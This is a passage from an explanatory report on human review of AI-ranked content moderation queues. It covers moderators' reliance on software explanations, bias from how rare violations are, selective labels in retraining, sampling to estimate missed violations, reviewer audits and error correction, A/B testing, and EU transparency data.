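The general statement made no difference to speed. The highlighted version saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average 18.14 seconds. Over eight hours of continuous reviewing, that comes to about 35 minutes. With the highlighted version, 36% of the moderators became significantly faster, 12% became slower, and the rest showed no clear change. All those who slowed down had started with the highlighted version, so they may still have been getting used to the unfamiliar posts.

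The study also included posts with mistakes. In each setting, 80% of the posts were hateful and had correct explanations, 10% were hateful but had wrong explanations, and 10% broke no rule. Neither format significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on the posts with mistakes.

That result is encouraging, but only part of the study tests over-reliance. A moderator who accepts a wrong explanation of a hateful post still reaches the right decision, because the post does break the rules. Over-reliance would show up in decisions on the harmless posts that the display presented as violations. Each moderator saw 80 of these in each setting, or about 2,000 decisions by the whole group, so a large effect would probably have shown up. The experiment didn't test the reverse mistake, in which software presents a violation as harmless. That mistake misled people in the experiment by Zhang and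 colleagues, and a low score beside a post could have the same effect in a real queue.

When the moderators saw only the post, their accuracy ranged from 73% to 92%. Crowdworkers supplied the answers counted as correct, so when a professional moderator disagreed with those answers, the moderator may have been right.

A survey after the experiment helps explain the difference between the two formats. Only 8% of the moderators consistently read the general statements, while 80% looked at them when in doubt and 12% ignored them. With the highlighted version, 60% used the explanations consistently. The general statements repeated rules experienced moderators already knew, whereas the highlights marked the part of the post that mattered. A wrong highlight could be more dangerous than a wrong general statement, because moderators are more likely to look at it. The experiment simulated software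 that was right much more often than the best available system, which had an F1 score of about 53% at producing such explanations.

### Disputes where no answer is clearly right

Many moderation decisions depend on which of two people to believe. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) used disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review site where users can vote on such cases. Fifty lay participants made 70 judgements each, half of them with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, based on users' votes and comments.

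The researchers added small cues to the disputes without changing the facts. One side might cite a platform rule, threaten consequences, offer or demand compensation, use technical terms or write at greater length. When participants saw no suggestions, each of the five cues moved them towards the business, in several cases even when the customer used it. Participants tended to see a business's threat as official and a customer's as an outburst.

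The suggestions weakened four of these biases. In disputes that contained a threat, for example, support for the customer was 12.1 percentage points higher among participants who saw suggestions than among those who didn't. Participants said the suggestions drew their attention back to the points in dispute.

But the suggestions strengthened the effect of citing a rule. Support for the business in those disputes was 8.3 points higher with suggestions than without. The suggestions also seem to have created a bias towards the side that cited an outside source, even though the citations were links that led nowhere. The group without suggestions hadn't shown this bias. One participant said the citations seemed more trustworthy "given the verification by AI", although nothing had verified them. On a moderation platform, a person might similarly assume that software had already checked a screenshot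 or a quoted law.

The experiment measured which side people supported, not whether they were right, so a move towards the suggestion isn't necessarily over-reliance. The suggestions were deliberately high quality, so the study can't show whether participants would have rejected bad advice. With 25 people in each group and ten kinds of cue, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Deciding in advance when to trust the model

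The experiments described so far showed the software's output next to each item. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, instead had people decide beforehand which items the model could handle, an approach they call *conditional delegation*. A person searches for a word, looks at how the model has classified comments containing it, and makes the word a rule if the model seems reliable on those comments. The system then reports a comment only if it contains a chosen word and the model predicts that it is toxic.

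Reddit's AutoModerator already lets moderators write keyword rules, but a plain rule applies to every comment with the keyword, so one for the word "you" would report a huge number of ordinary comments. The same keyword worked well as a delegation rule on Wikipedia's discussion pages, because the model could usually tell when "you" was part of a personal attack.

The researchers recruited 240 crowdworkers, who each wrote at least ten rules for either Wikipedia or Reddit comments. The model was trained on Wikipedia comments and did much worse on the Reddit comments, which were unlike its training data. Some participants wrote keyword rules without seeing the model. The others wrote delegation rules and saw the model's predictions. Some of them also saw the words behind each prediction highlighted, and some saw both the highlights and a list of the words the model relied on most.

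On both sites, delegation gave higher precision than using the model alone. It also gave higher precision than the plain rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit. Reddit participants who saw a list of the words that most influenced the model ended up with a less precise set of rules than those who never saw the model.

The reason may be one common swear word, which was a good sign of an attack on Wikipedia but which Reddit users also use in friendly conversation. Between 55% and 59% of the Reddit participants who saw the model's predictions made this word a rule, compared with at most 30% of those who wrote plain rules. Delegation therefore doesn't prevent over-reliance, because people can trust the model too much when they write a rule, and the rule then repeats the mistake on every comment it matches.

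Under delegation, the system acts only on comments that match a rule, so the experiment doesn't show how many toxic comments it would miss. The participants weren't moderators, but Lai and colleagues also let a version of their model report comments in a subreddit. The moderators there asked them to switch it off because it raised too many false alarms. Given the model's low precision on Reddit, that was a reasonable decision rather than under-reliance.

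### When violations are rare

In nearly all of these experiments, violations were common. In the test at Snapchat, 90% of the posts were hateful. On a real platform, the share of violations a moderator sees depends on which part of the ranking they review. A moderator near the top of a good ranking may find a violation in every second item, while one near the bottom may review fifty harmless items in a row. Laboratory research suggests that how often violations appear could affect people's judgement even if the screen shows no scores.

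In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a target object in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find a target tend to give up sooner and report that there is none. The closest equivalent in moderation is probably a long video or a crowded image in which the forbidden part is small. A moderator may be more likely to overlook that part after an hour of harmless videos.

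In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked which were blue. As the researchers made blue dots rarer, participants began to call some of the purple ones blue. The same thing happened when people judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical, and it persisted even when the researchers warned participants about it. A moderator whose queue contains fewer and fewer real threats might similarly start to remove heated but harmless arguments.

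The first effect would cause missed violations and the second wrongful removals, and both could occur in the same queue. Wolfe and colleagues' participants failed to notice an object, while Levari and colleagues' participants could see everything but changed their criteria. Spotting a hidden frame in a video is more like the first task, and judging a rude comment is more like the second.

Researchers don't yet seem to have tested either effect in a moderation queue, and none of the moderation experiments described here varied how rare violations were. Moderators have written rules, training and colleagues to consult, which may keep their standards steadier than those of laboratory participants. But they also do the work for months, whereas an experiment usually lasts about an hour.

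Changes in how software filters the queue could strengthen or weaken either effect. When a language model clears harmless items, as Meta's now does, violations make up a larger share of what is left, and moderators may miss fewer of them. Sending moderators a random sample of low-scoring items makes violations rarer, so moderators may miss more of those that appear. Violations would be less rare if those items were mixed into an ordinary queue than if they were reviewed as a separate batch.

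### Changing what the moderator sees

There is no agreed way to keep a moderator's judgement independent of the software. *Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026) reviews research from several disciplines and identifies 14 factors that influence whether people have a meaningful part in partly automated moderation. Mahlow also argues that what affects the quality of decisions made jointly by people and software is still poorly understood.

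An obvious remedy is to hide the score until the moderator has made a first judgement. The moderator can then change the decision after seeing the score, and the platform has a record of what they thought without it. None of the moderation experiments above tested this. In interviews, Schluger and colleagues had Wikipedia administrators judge conversations before seeing the risk scores, but they didn't compare the results with those of people who saw the scores first.

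Hiding the score would also have drawbacks. A second look takes time, and the score can't speed up the first one. Moderators may also be able to guess the score from an item's place in the ranked list. Even when software hands out items one at a time, a moderator who knows that the worst items come first can expect a violation at the start of a shift. When the score agrees with the first judgement, a moderator may become too confident to ask for a second opinion, a risk that also came up when moderators tried Venire.

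Some evidence about other remedies comes from a different task. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 crowdworkers check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Some of the figures were wrong. The researchers varied the conditions to see what would make people check more carefully:

- **More work for each correction.** Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They made fewer corrections and let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors.
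- **Errors at the start.** Some participants saw three wrong figures first and others saw three correct ones. This had no clear effect on how they checked the rest.
- **A bonus for accuracy.** An extra payment for the most accurate 10% made no difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence or because most people were already trying.

Participants' attitudes mattered more than any of these measures. Compared with participants who liked AI and automation, sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers measured attitudes for fewer than half of the participants.

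The kind of error made an even bigger difference. People caught 82% of the misspelt numbers but only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. If moderation works similarly, people will easily notice when software has highlighted the wrong word, but often miss that it has misapplied an exception for satire or news reporting. However, many moderation decisions have no definite right answer, unlike copying figures from a table.

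The result on extra work suggests a risk in any review tool that asks moderators to write a reason only when they disagree with the software. Agreeing is then quicker, so moderators under time pressure may disagree less often than they should. Asking for a short reason in a random sample of all decisions would avoid favouring either answer, though it would take more time.

Other proposals would change the display. Li and colleagues suggest replacing "consumer" and "merchant" with neutral labels, showing how uncertain a suggestion is, and marking unchecked claims as "to be verified". The "to be verified" label is meant to counter the false trust that participants placed in the dead links. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing explanations only for difficult posts. People judged at least 97% of the easy posts correctly with either kind of full explanation, so there was little to gain from the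 extra reading time on those posts. But the software would have to identify the difficult posts, and it can be wrong even when its confidence is high. Neither team tested these changes.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues question whether tools should use thresholds for flags. On Wikipedia, a tiny difference in score could triple an edit's chance of being reverted if it pushed the edit over a threshold. They point to the ranked list in Huggle, which encourages patrollers to start with the worst edits, so that scrutiny falls gradually with the score. This would remove the jump at the threshold, but they didn't compare the two designs. A ranked list would also need patrollers to follow its order, and the point where they stopped for the day would act as a new threshold.

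## How can a platform find out what its queue misses?

A platform can easily measure what share of the items its moderators reviewed broke a rule. It can't easily measure what share of all violations reached them, because it mostly knows whether an item broke a rule only if the item ranked high enough for someone to open. If 60% of reviewed items broke a rule, the ranking may be putting violations near the top, but it could be bringing moderators every violation or only a tenth of them.

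Statisticians call this problem *selective labels* because an earlier decision determines which cases get a true answer. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. Their main example was bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a court that detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have failed to appear or committed another crime, the outcomes that risk-assessment tools try to predict. Medical researchers call a similar problem *verification bias*. If doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who look ill, they can't tell how many illnesses they miss in everyone else.

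### How retraining can keep the gap open

Suppose people make threats in an older slang and a newer one. Each month, users write 1,000 suspicious posts in each slang, and 100 of every 1,000 are real threats. The classifier scores the older-slang posts at 0.10 and the newer-slang posts at 0.02. Moderators have time to review only 1,000 posts, so they review the higher-scored older-slang posts and find 100 threats. Because 10% of the posts scored 0.10 broke the rule, the classifier looks perfectly calibrated. The 100 threats in the newer slang stay up and don't appear in the review data.

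The platform then retrains the classifier on the month's decisions. If it leaves out the unreviewed posts, the classifier learns nothing about the newer slang and will probably score it low again. If it labels them harmless, the classifier trains on 1,000 posts in the newer slang, 100 of them mislabeled, and may score the slang even lower. Testing the classifier on reviewed posts would reveal neither problem.

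Platforms can easily mistake unseen material for harmless material. *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (2022) describes a tool for video moderators. At first, the tool's only examples of harmless footage came from videos in which nobody had marked a violation, and some of those videos may have contained violations in parts the moderator never watched. A later version added a reject button, which gave the team cleaner examples of harmless footage.

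LinkedIn also trains its ranking model on past human decisions from its own review queue. Search Engine Journal quotes the company as saying that it trained on a "representative sample" of these decisions and tested on a sample from another period. Such a sample represents what moderators reviewed, which may differ from what members posted. Moderators used to review the queue in order of arrival, so early training data didn't depend on the new model's scores. Once the model ranks the queue, later data will come mostly from items it scored highly, unless moderators still reach the bottom.

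Statisticians usually correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case it underrepresents. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that such methods often fail here, even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. Reweighting can't help with posts in the newer slang if moderators reviewed none of them. The paper proposes using experts' consistent decisions to help fill in missing outcomes, but no expert has decided on an item that never reached a moderator.

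*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the fields with selective labels, but no published study seems to have measured how much a moderation classifier deteriorates when a platform retrains it on its own queue. Meta built exploration into its bandit because it saw a need for labels on posts that the ranking would otherwise pass over, but its published test doesn't isolate the effect of those labels.

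### Random samples of unreviewed items

The most direct check is to have moderators review a random sample of the items nobody reviewed. Suppose 1,000,000 items went unreviewed last month, and moderators check 2,000 of them and find 6 violations. Each sampled item represents 500 unreviewed items, so the best estimate is 3,000 missed violations. A count of 6 is plausible when the expected count is anywhere from about 2.2 to 13, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 1,100 to 6,500. Checking 8,000 items would make the interval about half as wide, but at a minute each it would take 133 hours instead of 33.

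The same sample is much less informative about a small group. If 2% of the items are in Swahili, the sample contains about 40 Swahili items. Even if none of those 40 is a violation, the violation rate could still be 7%, which would mean 1,400 missed violations among the 20,000 Swahili items. To estimate the rate for Swahili more precisely, a platform has to sample more Swahili items.

The platform also needs separate samples of posts that scored too low to enter the queue, items that a language model cleared, and reports that software closed, because each group needs a different fix. Sampling items as they arrive avoids losing posts that their authors later delete. The platform can also add moderators' decisions on these samples to the training data, to provide labels for items that would otherwise go unreviewed because of the ranking.

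#### Checking suspicious items more often

When a platform samples content purely at random, reviewers spend most of their time on harmless items. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports that violations are often below 0.1% of the material Meta wants to measure, so the company samples likely violations more heavily. It can still get an unbiased estimate of how common violations are by weighting each sampled violation by the inverse of its chance of selection.

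For example, a platform might check 1 in 100 of the 100,000 unreviewed items with the highest scores and 1 in 1,000 of the other 900,000. If it finds 20 violations in the first group and 1 in the second, the estimate is 20 × 100 + 1 × 1,000 = 3,000 violations. That takes 1,900 reviews and finds 21 violations instead of 6. But the single low-scoring violation accounts for a third of the estimate. If the platform had found none in that group, the estimate would be 2,000, and if it had found two, 4,000.

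Pinterest, the image-sharing site, uses a formula of this kind every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give each item the weight:

*weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)*

The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and the classifier's score, respectively, affect an item's chance of selection. The small constant ε keeps that chance above zero for any item with at least one view, however low its score. If the sampler always skipped a group of items, no later correction could account for the violations in that group.

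Makhijani and colleagues simulated a more targeted check at Facebook. Software periodically queued posts for validation according to their type, their views so far and whether their score fell below a threshold. As the share of jobs used for validation rose, the system misclassified less high-severity content. A targeted check can find mistakes efficiently, but a platform can't use it to estimate how many remain among posts that don't meet its criteria.

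#### Why prevalence answers a different question

Platforms often publish *prevalence*, the share of views that went to violating content. Meta estimates it by sampling views instead of posts, because one violating post may have a million views and another none. This is a sensible way to measure users' exposure, but it doesn't count the items a queue missed.

Suppose the 3,000 missed violations include 10 posts with 100,000 views each and 2,990 posts with 10 views each. The 10 popular posts account for 97% of the violating views, so almost all the violating views in a sample would come from them. The platform could miss thousands of threats to people with small audiences while its prevalence hardly changed.

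Prevalence also combines two failures. Meta describes it as the views of violating content that it didn't prevent, either because it caught the violation too late or missed it altogether. A post that moderators removed after a million views counts the same as an unreviewed post with a million views. To separate slow reviews from missing ones, Meta would have to link each sampled view to the post's history in the queue.

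For very rare violations, Meta can publish only an upper limit on the share of views. Its example is a limit of 0.04% for terrorist propaganda, or no more than 4 views in 10,000. Its measurement covers places that account for more than 90% of views on Facebook and Instagram, but it leaves out private messages and doesn't sample every place for every type of violation.

User reports cannot replace sampling. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed reports. Labelling the samples with language models was about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than using human review alone. Before launching a measurement, Pinterest checks the models' labels against the majority vote of three people, and it continues to monitor the models afterwards.

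### Test items with known answers

Sampling unreviewed items tests the ranking, but it doesn't show whether moderators pay attention to the items they open. To check their attention, a platform can mix in test items it already knows the correct decision for.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, mixes test items called *review audits* into the queues where its volunteers review posts and suggested edits. These include very poor posts that were deleted, popular high-quality posts and nonsensical software-generated edits. Reviewers learn at once whether they passed, and repeated failures can lead to a suspension. The audits seem to have caught people who approved everything to earn badges, and some of those people reportedly returned as careful reviewers. But this evidence is testimony from the site's own community, and no controlled comparison seems to be public.

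Audits are only as reliable as the answers reviewers are graded against. Chris S, a moderator of the sister site Server Fault, wrote that most audits had high pass rates but that in some areas more than half of the attempts failed. He thought many of those test items could be judged either way. Several queues used one moderator's action as the correct answer, so a reviewer could fail by disagreeing with that person.

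Judging an individual moderator also takes many tests. If a moderator misses 5 of 50 planted violations, the true miss rate could be from about 3% to 22%. Good test items are clear, so passing them shows that a moderator is paying attention, but not that they can judge satire or a veiled threat well.

A platform could also run known violations through its ranking software, without publishing them, to see where they would land in the queue. This would reveal a classifier that fails on a particular language. But somebody has already found these violations, so the test could still leave out the kinds that everyone misses.

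### Second reviews and moderators' own mistakes

The estimate of 3,000 missed violations assumes that moderators judged the sample correctly. If they instead recognise 80% of violations and wrongly mark 5% of harmless items as violations, they would mark about 5 of the 6 violations in the 2,000-item sample and about 100 harmless items. The platform would then estimate more than 52,000 missed violations.

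If it knows the moderators' error rates, it can correct the estimate with a formula that Dobi and colleagues also use:

*true share = (marked share − false-positive rate) ÷ (share of violations recognised − false-positive rate)*

The marked share is 5.225%, so the formula gives (5.225 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 0.3%, which is correct. But the result is very sensitive to errors in the 5% figure. If moderators mark 4.9% of harmless items but the platform assumes 5%, the estimate falls from 3,000 to about 1,700. For rare violations, it is safer to have other people check every item the first moderator marked.

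The table shows how likely an item is to be a real violation after one, two or three people with these error rates have independently marked it.

| Violations in the group | One person | Two people | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 0.3% | 5% | 44% | 92% |

Two matching decisions may be enough near the top of a queue, but an item at the bottom that two people mark as harmful is still probably harmless.

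Facebook (2020) built a system called CLARA that estimates error rates without known correct decisions, using items that several people have reviewed. If one moderator often clears items that most colleagues remove, CLARA infers that this moderator probably misses violations. It jointly estimates each moderator's accuracy, the overall share of violations and the likely correct decision for each item, and it can use classifier scores as further evidence. It sends an item for another review only when its confidence in the decision is too low. According to Facebook, this can reduce the number of reviews by up to 20% compared with a majority vote.

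Such a system can still be misled when moderators all make the same mistake, as they did with the Polish post about transgender people, because repeated reviews make the wrong answer look certain. Facebook acknowledges that moderators tend to make the same mistakes on difficult items, and Meta's later system, Theodon, therefore lets each person's accuracy vary with the classifier's score.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a crowdworker who judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive. As the classifier's score rose, the worker recognised more of the positive sentences but also wrongly marked more of the negative ones as positive. If moderators behave similarly, they will miss a larger share of the violations among low-scoring items, which is where a platform looks for what its ranking missed. But the example comes from a different task and a single worker, chosen for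 having labelled the most sentences.

When moderators share a misunderstanding, a platform needs reviewers who know the rules better. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) ranks sources of labels by how much the company trusts them. The people who write the policy come first, followed by highly trained specialists, experienced lead reviewers and then the larger workforce. Experts are too few to review much, so Pinterest uses specialists' decisions as a reference set for testing everyone else. Experts can also be wrong, and *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023), from Google, treats human error as a risk in the audit.

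### Figures to watch every week

Samples and second reviews take time, but a platform can track some warning signs from its own records. It has to break these signs down by language, region and violation type, because an average can hide a queue that nobody is reviewing. In this invented example, a platform has users of two languages.

| Measure for one week | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
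| Items that arrived | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Share never reviewed | 10% | 80% |
| Median turnaround of reviewed items | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Age of the oldest waiting item | 2 days | 40 days |
| Appeals that a person decided | 300 | 5 |
| Decisions overturned on appeal | 30 (10%) | 2 (40%) |

Moderators seem to review items in language B faster, because turnaround time is measured only for the fifth of those items that they reviewed. The other four-fifths go unreviewed, but this is also hard to see in the combined figure for both languages, which is 17%.

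The other measures have weaknesses too. Automatic closure can make the oldest item in the queue look recent, so the platform should count items that software closed before anyone saw them as never reviewed. The 40% overturn rate is based on five appeals, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. An overturn rate is also hard to interpret if it combines appeals from authors, which reveal wrongful removals, with appeals from people whose reports failed, which reveal missed violations. A low rate isn't reassuring if software closes most appeals before anyone reads them.

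### Testing a change before and after it goes live

Before changing the queue's order, a platform can replay past items through a simulator such as Facebook's QUEST. QUEST uses records of when items arrived, how their views grew, how long each review took and when moderators were working.

Selective labels also limit this method. Suppose a new ranking would send moderators 500 items that the old one never reached. The simulator can predict how long those items would wait, but not whether they broke a rule, because nobody reviewed them. A platform that assumes they were harmless will underestimate the new ranking. Labels from random samples would make the comparison fairer.

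The standard way to test a live change is an *A/B test*, which applies the new version to a random half of the cases and the old version to the rest. In a review queue, the two halves can affect each other. Makhijani and colleagues call such tests challenging because each moderator may work on several queues, so a change to one queue affects the others.

Suppose a platform tests a new formula on one group of posts and keeps the old formula for another. The two groups share moderators who can do 1,000 reviews a day, each group normally gets 500, and each review prevents one unit of harm. The new formula gives its group higher scores, so that group gets 700 reviews and the other gets 300. In the test, the new formula appears to prevent more than twice as much harm as the old one. But the moderators still prevent 1,000 units in total, and they would prevent the same amount if the platform used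 the new formula for every post.

Giving each test group its own moderators prevents spillovers between groups, but smaller teams handle bursts of work less efficiently. A platform can also switch whole markets to the new order or alternate between the two orders over time, but markets differ, and a backlog from one period can carry over into the next. In the main text of their paper on Meta's bandit, Avadhanula and colleagues don't explain how the company divided moderators between the two rankings it tested, so it's hard to judge whether spillovers affected the 13% gain.

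*Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026) describes how Pinterest estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to violating items, without labelling a new sample for every experiment. It sorts items into groups by classifier score, estimates the share of violations in each group once, and applies those shares to the views in each version being tested. If 0.1% of low-scoring and 10% of high-scoring views are violations, a version that sends 1% of views to high-scoring items has an estimated prevalence of about 0.2%. Halving the share of views that go to high-scoring items lowers the estimate to about 0.15%.

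These estimates closely matched the reference measurements in several large tests. But they depend on each score group having the same share of violations in both halves. A better review queue could make those shares differ, because moderators remove violations and leave up harmless items with the same scores. Testing a new queue order would therefore probably require fresh labels from both halves.

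### What outsiders can check

People outside a company can't run most of these checks. In the EU, the Digital Services Act gives them two main sources of data, which cover only part of what happens in a queue.

The first is the transparency report. Article 15 requires platforms to publish how many notices of illegal content they received, how many they processed automatically, and the median time they took to act. For complaints, which include appeals, they must publish the median time to a decision and the number of decisions they reversed. They must also publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break those indicators down by official EU language and to report how many people moderate in each.

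The median time to act on a notice is little guide to the slowest cases. If a platform acts on 51 notices within an hour and 49 after a month, the median is under an hour. The median also leaves out notices that are still waiting, because they have no completion time yet. Outsiders can't count the unreviewed notices by subtracting actions from notices, because a moderator may have reviewed a notice and correctly left the post up.

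The second source is the European Commission's database of *statements of reasons*, the explanations that platforms must give users whose content they restrict. Each entry records the type of violation, whether software detected the content and whether software made the decision. It also gives the dates of the post and the restriction, so researchers can compare delays and automation between platforms. But the delay includes the time before anyone flagged the post, and the entry doesn't show when the post entered a queue or what ranked above it.

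Posts that a platform leaves up without restriction don't appear in the database. Outsiders therefore can't use either source to reconstruct the order of a queue or count the items nobody reviewed. They can draw their own random samples of public posts where a platform gives them access, as Tonneau and colleagues did with Twitter, and measure how many violations remain online. Even then, they can't tell whether a moderator misjudged a post or never saw it.

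Organisations that report illegal content can also measure how long a platform takes to respond. Article 16 requires a platform to tell identifiable people who submit notices what it decided and whether it used automated means. A hotline could log when it sent each notice and when the answer came, then compare the delays by language and type of violation. Trusted flaggers could do the same, but their notices have legal priority, so they would probably wait less time than ordinary users.
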